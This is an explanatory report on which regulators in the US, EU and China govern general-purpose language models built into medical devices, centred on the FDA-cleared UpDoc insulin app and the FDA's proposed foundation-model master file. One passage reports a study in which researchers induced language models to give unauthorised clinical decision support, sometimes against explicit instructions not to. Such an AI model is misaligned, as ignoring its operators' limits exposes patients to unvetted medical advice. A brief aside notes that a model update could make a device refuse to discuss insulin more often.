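# Who Regulates a General-Purpose AI Model Once It Is Used as a Medical Device

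## The model, the product and the regulators

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many tasks and that companies build into their products. The same model can draft a contract, translate a recipe and explain a blood test. A medical device is a product for diagnosing, treating, monitoring or preventing disease. In the United States, the European Union and China, the term covers software as well as hardware such as scanners and pacemakers, and device laws apply to products with a medical purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose when the company that trained it releases it. Medical use begins later, when a company builds the model into a medical product, a hospital uses it on patient records, or people ask it about their chest pain. Which regulator then has authority, and over whom, depends on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse.

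### An insulin assistant and the parties behind it

In an imaginary example, a small company builds an insulin-dosing assistant using a language model it rents access to from the firm that trained it. The company's software sends the model a patient's glucose readings, weight, recent meals and last few doses. The model returns a recommended dose with a short explanation, and the software shows both to a nurse. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar far enough to kill them. A hospital buys the assistant, connects it to its records and uses it on the diabetes ward.

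The model here is the trained network, which other customers can use for unrelated tasks. The product is everything the company sells under the assistant's name: the model, the instructions sent with each request, the checks on the answer, the screen and the label. Its use in care is what happens on the ward, including which patients the staff use it for and whether the nurse checks the number.

A mistake can start with the model, the company or the hospital. The model might confuse the two common units for glucose, in which the same reading is 10 mmol/L or 180 mg/dL. The company might have forgotten to set an upper limit on the dose. The hospital might use the assistant on children when the label says adults. In each case the nurse sees only a wrong number and can't tell from it where the mistake started.

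The model provider trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others, either through an online interface or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The device maker puts a product with a medical purpose on the market under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. One organisation can have more than one of these roles. A model provider that launches its own diagnostic product also becomes a device maker, and a hospital that builds a dosing tool from downloaded weights both makes and deploys it.

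Medical device laws have terms for the maker of a device and the hospital that uses it. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, a "manufacturer" makes a device, or has one made, and markets it under its own name, while "health institution" covers hospitals and similar bodies. China regulates devices under the State Council's *医疗器械监督管理条例* (2000), the Regulation on the Supervision and Administration of Medical Devices, last revised in December 2024. Its nearest terms are "registrant", the holder of a product's registration certificate, and "use unit", an institution that uses devices to provide medical services.

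The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has no term for the model provider. Its list of "economic operators" consists of manufacturers, their authorised representatives, importers, distributors, and firms that assemble or sterilise certain sets of devices. A firm that only rents out a language model is none of these. It is a supplier, like the maker of a chip inside an infusion pump. Unlike the chip maker, though, it can change its component after the device is in use, and a model update may alter every product built on the model.

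### Why purpose and not capability

Lawmakers started from what a product is for rather than what it can do, and there are practical reasons for that. A capability test would cover far too many products, including spreadsheets and pocket calculators, which can work out an insulin dose. It would also leave reviewers with nothing definite to measure. The MDR defines a device's "performance" as its ability to achieve the purpose its maker has stated, and the clinical evaluation has to verify safety and performance when people use the device as the maker intended. An assistant for dosing adults on a hospital ward has a patient population, a set of acceptable answers and an error rate that reviewers can check, whereas a model that can do many tasks has no single error rate.

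A general-purpose model fits medical device rules poorly even after a company has picked a purpose for it. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines what happens when a company fine-tunes such a model (trains it further) for one medical task and then has to make claims about its safety under the MDR. The company must define, estimate, mitigate and monitor the product's risks. This method depends on knowing what the product does, which is difficult because the adapted model keeps its general capabilities.

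The larger weakness is that a company can disclaim a medical purpose without removing the model's ability to serve it. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether they could induce two popular language models to give decision support of the kind that regulators treat as a device function. Both did so readily across a range of scenarios, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised neither for that use. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from the research institute where Weissman is a senior fellow, adds that the models did this even when instructed not to, most often in simulated emergencies. Two models are a small sample, and the researchers were trying to get this result. Still, a test based on capability would have classified both models as devices,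 whereas under a test based on intended purpose their answers are at most evidence of the providers' intent.

Providers of general-purpose models warn against relying on them for clinical decisions, but *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that EU law uses software's stated purpose to decide whether it informs a clinical decision or drives it, whereas an AI tool's real influence depends on how people behave around it. A hospital nurse who has accepted forty sensible dose recommendations in a row may not check the forty-first, even if the label calls for professional judgment.

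### The legal tests

In the United States, section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, roughly, as an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the FDA applies the same definition to generative AI and adds only that generative methods must be integral to what the device does. Congress has conditionally exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions.

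Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), the FDA determines a product's intended use from the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Their claims and advertising can show this intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A firm's knowledge that customers use the product for an unadvertised purpose can also count, but the FDA does not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use solely because it knows that clinicians use its device that way.

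As worded, that limit protects products that already have the FDA's permission as devices, or an exemption from needing it. A general-purpose model has neither, so a provider that knows doctors ask its chatbot about doses cannot assume the limit protects it. That does not mean the FDA would ever build a case on such knowledge alone.

The European test considers a narrower range of evidence. Under Article 2(1) of the MDR, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Article 2(12) bases that intention on the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation. It does not list how customers use the software. Recital 19, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, excludes software for general purposes "even when used in a healthcare setting". A hospital therefore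 does not turn a general chatbot into a device merely by using it. Because promotional statements count, a disclaimer in small print should be little help to a company whose advertisements promise a diagnosis.

Article 103 of the Chinese State Council's regulation defines medical devices as instruments, equipment and similar articles for use on the human body, "including the computer software they need", for purposes that include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The definition does not mention the maker's intention, but officials must consider a device's intended purpose when they set its risk class, and the label must state the product's scope of use. Separate guidance narrows the test for AI software.

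The insulin assistant meets all three definitions because its maker sells it for treating diabetes. The rented model inside it meets none of them as long as its provider sells it for general use. The American regulation also covers the handover between the two companies, at least by analogy. It requires a seller that intends a product for different uses from its supplier's to label it for those uses, so the medical purpose belongs to the company that added it.

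### What each authority can reach

The FDA regulates medical devices through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. The agency's authority over software covers only functions that meet the definition of a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Device makers must report adverse events and run a quality system, and they need permission before selling riskier devices. By its own count, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. It has no general power over AI companies, and it does not license doctors or hospitals, because the states do that.

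The FDA addressed the position of model providers in a discussion paper in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency expects many generative AI devices to rely on models from other companies, which it calls foundation models, but holds that the finished device is what needs evaluating. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device's sponsor would remain responsible for demonstrating safety and effectiveness. Katten notes that monitoring after sale may also have to cover the underlying foundation model. That would be awkward for the company behind the insulin assistant, which would have to monitor a model it cannot inspect or keep from changing, with only its contract to get information from the provider. None of this is settled policy. The FDA's page on the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation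 of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess most medical software before sale. EU states designate these bodies, and makers apply to them for assessment. The maker then affixes the CE marking to declare that the product meets EU law. National authorities police the market afterwards and decide borderline cases. The European Commission can also rule for the whole Union on whether a product or a category of products counts as a device, and in principle it could do so for health chatbots as a group. Under Article 6 of the MDR, a company that offers people in the Union a diagnostic or therapeutic service online must use devices that comply, even if the company is foreign and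 never sells the devices there.

Europe also has a law that applies directly to the model provider, the AI Act of 2024. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers but does not certify medical devices. A notified body can refuse the insulin assistant a certificate but cannot order the provider to change the model. The Act places its heaviest duties for AI systems on those it classes as high-risk, which include most AI devices that need a notified body. A device maker can therefore face two laws over one product, and the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions about how they apply together.

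Chinese regulators divide the work by activity. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) oversees devices nationally, with provincial and city counterparts below it. Once a device is in a hospital, the drug and device regulators supervise its quality, and the health authorities, headed by the National Health Commission, supervise how staff use it. Hospitals may not use a device that lacks its legally required registration. If the goods are worth 10,000 yuan or more, the fine is 5 to 20 times their value, though a hospital that made the required checks and can prove it did not know the device was unregistered may escape the penalty. Where necessary, inspectors may extend an inspection to outside firms that supply products or services for making or using devices. That wording could include a model provider, but the power to inspect a provider does not oblige it to make the model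 safe for medicine.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) assesses and lists generative AI services offered to the Chinese public, a procedure known as CAC filing. Filing does not give permission to sell a medical device. The China chapter of Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), by the law firm Fangda Partners, reports that the CAC and the industry ministry lead joint enforcement campaigns on technology but in practice defer to the NMPA and other specialist authorities on healthcare. According to the same chapter, authorities have penalised the use of unregistered AI medical software, but there is no publicly reported recall or warning specific to healthcare AI.

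### Risk classes

How much a device is checked before sale depends on its risk class. The three systems use similar names for their classes, but they can classify the same product differently.

| | Lower risk | Middle | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Class I: general controls, usually no review before sale | Class II: usually 510(k) clearance | Class III: premarket approval, with clinical evidence |
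| European Union | Class I: usually the maker's own declaration | Classes IIa and IIb: notified body | Class III: notified body, strictest assessment |
| China | Class I: filing with the city authority | Class II: registration with the province | Class III: registration with the NMPA |

A 510(k) clearance is the FDA's permission to sell a device that its maker has shown to be substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through de novo classification.

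Most AI-enabled devices in the United States have so far been in Class II, and the insulin assistant might well be placed there too. In Europe, software that informs treatment decisions starts in Class IIa, but moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A dosing tool could therefore be in Class III. Chambers explains that Chinese guidance also puts software in Class III if it assists decisions with an algorithm not yet well established in medical use, which might include the insulin assistant. The rented model has no class in any of the three systems, because only devices are classified.

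The device maker therefore holds the clearance or certificate for a product whose most important part belongs to another company and whose effects depend on a hospital's staff. Suppose the assistant starts recommending doses that are too high. Someone ought to have tested for that, someone ought to notice it, and someone has to be able to stop it. In any real case, it matters whether those duties fall on the model provider, which can change the model, the hospital, which sees the patients, or the device maker, and whether the party with the duty has the means to carry it out.

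## A language-model device cleared by the FDA: UpDoc

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, made by a small Californian company of the same name. It is much like the imaginary insulin assistant. The one large difference is that UpDoc uses a language model to talk with patients but a fixed set of rules to work out the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists it under K253281 as a drug-dose calculator and shows that the agency took 85 days to decide.

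Most of the public detail comes from two other documents, neither of which mentions artificial intelligence or a language model. One is a summary that the company wrote and the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. The other is the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a six-page account of the review.

### The conversation and the dose

UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets it up for each patient through a web portal, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides what should happen if the patient reports low or high blood sugar or particular symptoms.

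At home, the patient records glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing, chatting or speaking to the app. A Bluetooth meter or continuous glucose monitor can also send readings directly. Software in the cloud applies the clinician's rule to this data, and the app tells the patient how much insulin to take until the next adjustment.

The cloud software has two parts, a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service". *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes the dosing logic as a locked, deterministic algorithm, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose, and says the language model handles the conversation. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reaches the same view in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), partly by inferring it from the company's patents. On its reading,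 the model turns what the patient says into structured entries, such as a glucose value, and the rules then act on those entries. The FDA's documents fit this account, since they require certain later changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic".

This design removes the most obvious danger, a model that invents a dose, but the model could still record the wrong facts. If a patient reported a fasting glucose of 108 mg/dL, which is within a typical target range, and the model entered 180, the rules would correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number. Averaging over several readings reduces the effect of a single mistake, and a default safeguard limits each change to 20%, so a dose of 30 units could rise to at most 36 in one step.

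A missed symptom might do more harm. When a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. If the model failed to record that the patient had mentioned dizziness, UpDoc would not lock.

### The older device

The FDA calls the older device in a 510(k) comparison the predicate. UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. Both are Class II devices under a sparse regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators". The regulation, which the FDA also uses for drug-dose calculators, has no requirements specific to AI.

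| | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad or linked meter | Keypad, chat, voice or linked device |
| Symptoms | Not among the inputs | Can change the dose or lock the app |
| Limit on one dose change | 20%, or just under 30% for some increases | 20% by default, but the clinician can set another limit |
| Dose increases | At most weekly | Every 3 to 10 days, as the clinician decides |
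| Insulin products | 11 | 14 |

The company presented the conversation as a new way of entering data. If the FDA had seen this as a new intended use, UpDoc could not have relied on d-Nav. Because the use stayed the same, the company only had to show that the differences in technology raised no new issues and left the device as safe and effective as d-Nav. Innolitics thinks the FDA probably accepted a 510(k), rather than requiring de novo classification, because the use was narrow and tightly controlled.

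The table also shows a change unrelated to language models. D-Nav's software has a built-in limit on dose changes, while UpDoc lets the prescriber alter the limit. The clinician does not approve each dose but is responsible for the plan that produces them.

### What the company tested

UpDoc's maker submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and human-factors tests, which check whether people can use a product without dangerous errors. According to the maker's summary, "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA's review says the patients and clinicians in the usability studies were representative of the intended users and could carry out all critical tasks safely, but it doesn't give the number of participants or an error rate. Neither document reports how often UpDoc records a reading or symptom incorrectly during a conversation, which is the figure a hospital would most want.

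The only numerical standards concern future changes. Along with the device, the FDA cleared a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make without a new submission, such as adding new insulins, supporting Spanish or Mandarin and updating the maximum dose that a clinician can configure. The revised software must pass every automated test and make no unit-conversion errors, and data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. Conventional code can meet standards like these, but it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that a language model that interprets speech would meet them.

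The closest thing to a published trial of UpDoc is a study of its forerunner. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a voice program on an Amazon smart speaker with 32 adults from four Stanford clinics. Sharif Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. Half the patients checked in with the speaker daily and received insulin dose instructions under a plan their clinician had approved. The other half received usual care and a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

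After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients using the program had their fasting glucose under control, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the program and more than 56 days in usual care, because fewer than half the usual-care patients reached it before the trial ended. Patients using the program averaged 7.3 dose adjustments, compared with 1.6 in usual care. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and mild episodes were about equally common, at 11 and 10.

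The results are large for such a small trial, but they are weak evidence for the product the FDA cleared. The program tested in the trial was "rules based and deterministic" and ran on Alexa, not on a large language model. All the patients spoke English, most of the data were self-reported, and glucose control in the comparison group got worse, which may have exaggerated the benefit. The trial supports frequent adjustment under a fixed protocol, but it can't show whether a language model processes patients' speech correctly.

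### Whether UpDoc counts as generative AI

UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026, six months after receiving it. The company described its product as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models, and listed Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health among its early users (UpDoc, 2026). Two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

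The brief's timing could explain that conflict, but not a later one. In September, MedTech Dive reported that a government spokesperson said the FDA had still not authorised a generative AI-enabled device. Innolitics had wondered in June whether the company was announcing a second, newer clearance, but that would not resolve the conflict, because the spokesperson's statement would also rule out a second clearance.

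The most likely explanation is that the FDA counts a device as generative AI-enabled only if generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, defines this as playing a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enabling its output. UpDoc's primary function is to provide insulin instructions, which the rules calculate. Patients can always enter their glucose by hand, so the calculation should still work with the language model switched off. On this reading, UpDoc contains a language model but is not a generative AI-enabled device, so the company and the government are both right.

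The FDA has not publicly explained how it classified UpDoc, and the other view is also reasonable. The company markets the conversation as a central feature. For a patient who only speaks to the app, the model supplies the information used to set every dose and may also deliver the dosing instruction. The word "functionality" is broad enough to cover that.

UpDoc is a medical device whether or not it counts as generative AI, but that classification affects how useful its clearance is as a precedent. If UpDoc counts as generative AI, the FDA has already cleared such a device without clinical testing, and competitors can cite that clearance. If it doesn't, the clearance mainly helps companies that keep the language model out of the clinical decision. A law firm cited by Digital Health Insights recommends that developers do this because it seems to make validation easier.

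The FDA could also change the evidence it asks for. Its August 2026 discussion paper suggests testing generative devices on unit conversions, accents and the recognition of emergencies, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). All three tests would be relevant to UpDoc's conversation, whatever the FDA calls the product. The discussion paper also places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on its risk scale, even when the software only gives information.

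The FDA's count of generative AI devices, currently zero, is therefore a poor guide to how many medical products use a language model. A hospital that read only the clearance documents would not learn that UpDoc contains a language model.

### The finished device and the rented model

The FDA documents do not name the language model. Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud service and models from Google. Whether the cleared version uses any of these is not public. If it does, the model provider supplies part of an FDA-cleared device but does not appear in the device's public record.

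American law permits this because the FDA clears finished devices. The clearance letter places the usual duties of a device maker on the company behind UpDoc. The legal definition of a device includes components, but the FDA's quality-system rule exempts companies that make only components. The agency also considers foundation models generally not intended for use as devices. A company that rents out a general-purpose model therefore does not take on quality-system duties to the FDA just because a customer builds a device on it.

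The Quality Management System Regulation, in effect since February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and deals with components through the device maker. The device maker must choose suppliers according to the risk their products pose, set requirements for what it buys and check that the purchases meet them. Where applicable, it must also have a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making significant changes.

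These controls suit a part such as a glucose sensor, which the buyer can specify, inspect on delivery and reject if it fails. A rented model stays on the provider's computers, so the buyer has no delivery to inspect. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that an outside model can affect when a device refuses a request and how it formats an answer. In a product like UpDoc, a model update might make the device refuse to discuss insulin more often, or change how it writes a number that the dosing software has to read.

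The device maker would first have to notice such a change and then judge whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the company needs a new 510(k), and if not, it still has to review, approve and document the change. UpDoc's change control plan has no category for replacing or updating the language model, so the company could not treat a new model as a change the FDA had already cleared. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and may have to do so after the provider has switched models.

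A careful device maker can reduce the problem. Innolitics advises negotiating a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, and has proposed rerunning a performance test every night to detect unannounced model changes. A device maker would have more control if it ran downloaded weights on its own computers. Otherwise, much depends on bargaining power, and a start-up with $18 million in funding has little against the largest technology companies. The FDA has long held that a device maker using off-the-shelf software gives up control over that software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has now asked for comments on how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to outside models, and on a confidential file that model developers could submit to the agency.

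In September 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, had selected it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system, in an initiative that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have joined. UpDoc may therefore soon have closer ties to these companies, but joining a development project does not in itself make any of them the maker of the resulting device.

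### When the device maker owns the model

Aidoc, which makes software for radiologists, trained its own foundation model and has FDA clearance for products built on it, so it is both the model provider and the device maker. It can find out what data went into the model, decide when to change it, and keep an old version running while it tests a new one. Its quality-system duties cover the model as part of its device design. Aidoc still has to check any change to the model against every product that uses it, but no other company can force a change on it.

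Aidoc's clearances do not necessarily contradict the government's statement about generative AI, because a foundation model can be used in software that only flags suspicious scans and generates no text. Drafting a radiology report does require generating text, and Aidoc has only a breakthrough designation for that, according to MarketScale's *FDA clears UpDoc's LLM diabetes app* (2026).

RecovryAI received the same designation in March 2026 for a generative AI application that patients use directly. Breakthrough status gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers and priority review when it applies. It does not permit the company to sell the device or mean that the FDA has found it safe and effective. RecovryAI still needs clearance, de novo classification or premarket approval for any function that requires one. By contrast, an FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from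 the requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect real-world data. A hospital that sees "FDA breakthrough device" in a sales brochure should still ask for the clearance number.

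## The FDA's proposed confidential file for foundation models

The company behind UpDoc is legally responsible for a device that contains another company's language model, and it may know little about that model beyond what the provider publishes. On 18 August 2026, the FDA suggested a partial remedy in a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI devices. A model provider could send confidential information about its model directly to the agency, and FDA reviewers could use it when they assess a medical device built on that model. The paper also covers how to rank the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

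The paper is not guidance, and the FDA says it does not set out the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Lenz (2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) thinks the suggestions for testing before sale fit the FDA's current processes, but those for monitoring after sale may need new legal authority.

The FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. According to Covington, many people had expected draft guidance instead, and formal policy could still be months or years away. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance following years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions. For example, the first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. If that happens again, device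 makers may learn more from the next few clearances than from the current paper.

### The risk grid

The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", so it proposes to rank devices by what they do, not by the kind of model inside them. One axis of its grid is how independently the software acts. The lowest level is information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score. Next is information that points to an action, such as advice to go to an emergency department, then action under a clinician's supervision, and finally action without supervision. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

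Innolitics gives several of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though it is only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both act without supervision, but a mistake with the stroke drug is much more likely to kill someone.

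The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not lower a function's place on the grid. It would look at whole conversations, because a chat can drift from general information into instructions for the patient. Functions for patients might rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, since patients usually can't check the answer. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

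Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard that device makers already use to manage risk by assessing the probability and severity of harm. The grid replaces probability with independence, on the reasoning that less oversight means fewer chances to catch an error. This is a rough substitute, because a very accurate program that acts alone may harm fewer people than an inaccurate one whose advice a tired nurse approves. But the tests are supposed to establish accuracy, and the grid only helps decide how much testing a device needs.

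Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to Classes I, II and III. The grid also cannot show whether a function is a medical device at all, which is the most important question for many developers.

### Testing the finished device

The range of possible questions and answers is too large to test exhaustively, so the FDA bases its approach on how medicine assesses doctors, who aren't tested on every patient they might meet. The agency proposes standardised tests, then a check in more realistic conditions, then continued assessment in use.

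The first stage, benchmarking, would not involve treating patients. The paper lists ten areas, and the device maker would test those that fit its product's purpose and risk. Three areas concern safety and cover whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope and expresses uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including calculating and gathering information. Two concern whether performance stays consistent across repeated runs, rephrased questions and different groups of patients, and one covers software that plans and carries out tasks itself. Graders should be independent of both the device maker and the model provider. An AI could also grade the answers if it met the same standard of independence.

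Good benchmark results may not carry over to a busy clinic. The FDA therefore describes five forms of "clinical confirmation":

- running the device on past patient data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

Not every device would need the last of these. Lenz considers the two stages ordinary verification and validation under new names, and thinks the FDA skipped an earlier problem. A company needs to specify what its device should do before it can set a pass mark, but the paper gives no advice on how to write that specification for a device whose outputs vary.

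All of these tests apply to the finished device, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This is sensible, because the instructions, patient data and checks that a company adds can make the same model much safer or more dangerous. It also means that if ten companies build insulin products on one model, each has to test its own product and cannot rely on a single test by the model's provider.

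A device maker can't always interpret its test results without information from the model's provider. Public medical test questions may have been in the model's training data, so a high score could reflect memorization more than skill. The FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. The device maker can write new questions to avoid it, but only the provider can check what the training data contained.

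### What a model provider would file

The FDA was already aware of this problem in November 2024, when it held an advisory meeting on generative AI. *Generative AI*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), records that Aldo Badano, an FDA official, listed foundation models not developed by the device maker among the scientific challenges for regulators. The agency has proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to address the problem.

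Hall Render explains that either a model's developer or a platform provider could submit a confidential file. A cloud company that rents out another firm's model might therefore submit the part it knows about, such as how it hosts the model and what it logs. The file would be based on a model card or system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A footnote in the paper lists what the FDA would like to see, and the right-hand column of this table gives examples of what each item could settle about an insulin product.

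| Item in the file | A question it might answer |
|---|---|
| Architecture | What type of model is this, and what kinds of input can it take? |
| Origin of the training data | Has the model already seen the test questions? |
| Known failures in healthcare | Does it confuse mmol/L with mg/dL? |
| Benchmark results by subgroup | Does it understand some dialects less well? |
| Guardrails | When will it refuse to discuss insulin? |
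| Commitments to give notice of updates | How long does the device maker have to test a new version? |
| Availability of audit logs | Can anyone reconstruct what the model returned to a patient? |

A device maker could refer to the file in its application only with the model provider's permission. The provider would therefore choose which customers benefit, and could presumably refuse a company that competes with its own health products.

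The FDA already has master file programmes for drugs and devices. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares the proposed file to the drug version. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its ingredients or manufacturing method to the drug companies that buy its capsules. The FDA needs those details to assess a drug that comes in the capsule, so the capsule maker gives them to the agency. Innolitics reports that when it asked the FDA about a foundation model in 2024, the agency, according to its minutes, suggested using the device programme for a model that serves as a component of someone else's device. The new proposal would mostly adapt an existing procedure and encourage providers to use it.

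The comparison with capsules is limited because a chemist can predict much about how a capsule will dissolve from its contents, but nobody can predict from a language model's architecture whether it will misinterpret the speech of a patient with a strong accent. The most useful items for a reviewer are likely to be known failures, results by subgroup and promises about updates, because these describe how the model behaves or when it might change.

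Applied Clinical Trials reports that a master file would not authorise the model for any use in a device. A provider that filed one could not truthfully advertise an "FDA-approved model". This follows from the rule about finished devices, because a file about the model contains nothing about the dose limits, screen or instructions that another company adds.

Confidentiality is also a problem because the device maker, which has the legal duty to control the risk, might never see the file. Suppose the file shows that a model often drops the decimal point when it converts units. FDA reviewers could ask the device maker for a test that exposes the error, but the device maker might not see the finding itself. This hardly matters for drug capsules, because the buyer can measure how a capsule dissolves, but an unusual failure in a language model is much harder to find without a hint. A master file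 would therefore help the FDA more than the device maker, unless the provider also shared the safety findings with its customers and kept only its trade secrets for the FDA.

### Why a provider might not bother

In Question 25 the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. To take part, a provider would have to prepare the file, keep it current as its models change, and trust the agency with details of training data that it may not have given to anyone else. Some providers may also worry that a document about their model's failures in healthcare would look like evidence that they intend it for medical use. That risk seems small, because the FDA considers foundation models generally not intended for use as devices.

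A file mainly benefits the provider's customers. Innolitics thinks it could still help a provider stand out, because device makers would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. This could work if several providers offer models of similar quality and medical customers are worth competing for. One large provider might then file and push the others to follow. But a start-up that needs the best model available will probably rent it with or without a file, so the provider loses nothing by not filing.

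The FDA could make filing more attractive by giving devices that refer to a file a quicker or lighter review. But it can't reduce the review much while each device maker has to prove independently that its product is safe. The rule that a provider's paperwork can't replace device testing therefore removes much of the commercial reason to file.

Requiring providers to file would raise a question of legal authority that the paper does not address. The FDA might get some of the same effect by asking for model information in applications for high-risk devices and leaving the device maker to obtain it. Providers that wanted the business would then have a reason to cooperate, but a provider that refused would lose only a customer, even though the device maker would lose its product.

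A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the device makers that use the model, and little reason to submit a master file for their benefit. These device makers have the advantage that nobody else can change a copy running on their own computers, but they could still lack the information about its training history and known failures that a master file would hold.

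### When the provider changes the model

A master file would describe a model at a particular time. In Question 24, the FDA asks about later changes started by the provider rather than the device maker. Covington mentions contracts and technical means as possible safeguards.

The simplest technical way to guard against model changes is version pinning, in which the device keeps using one fixed version of the model even after the provider releases a newer one. This works only as long as the provider keeps the old version running. Even then, the answers may still change if the provider runs separate content filters and updates them without changing the model. A contract clause requiring ninety days' notice would give the device maker time to test the replacement, but no right to keep the old version if the replacement fails.

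The FDA suggests testing a modified device against the same capabilities as before, using the results from its original review as the baseline. If the device maker has notice of a new model version, it can repeat these benchmarks before the model reaches patients. Without notice, it has to check for changes continually, for example with the nightly test that Innolitics has proposed.

A nightly test finds large changes quickly but small ones slowly. Suppose an unannounced update raises the rate at which a device misreads glucose values from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and the company tests 500 new cases every night. It would see about one error every two nights before the update and three every two nights after it, which are hard to tell apart. An alarm set at four or more errors in one night would produce less than one false alarm a year, but would take about two weeks on average to detect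 the update. With 5,000 cases a night and a suitably higher threshold, the company would usually notice within a night or two, though patients would still have used the changed device in the meantime.

The device maker also has to know what the law requires once it finds a change. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the company's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be safest for a high-risk device, but it depends on the old model staying available during the review. If a provider withdrew a model on 60 days' notice and the review of its replacement took 85 days, as UpDoc's review did, the device would have no authorised model for 25 days.

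A predetermined change control plan, like the one the FDA cleared with UpDoc, could avoid some of that delay. Innolitics describes such plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". A company could go further than UpDoc's maker did by listing "the next version of the same model" as a planned change and committing to rerun every benchmark with the same pass marks.

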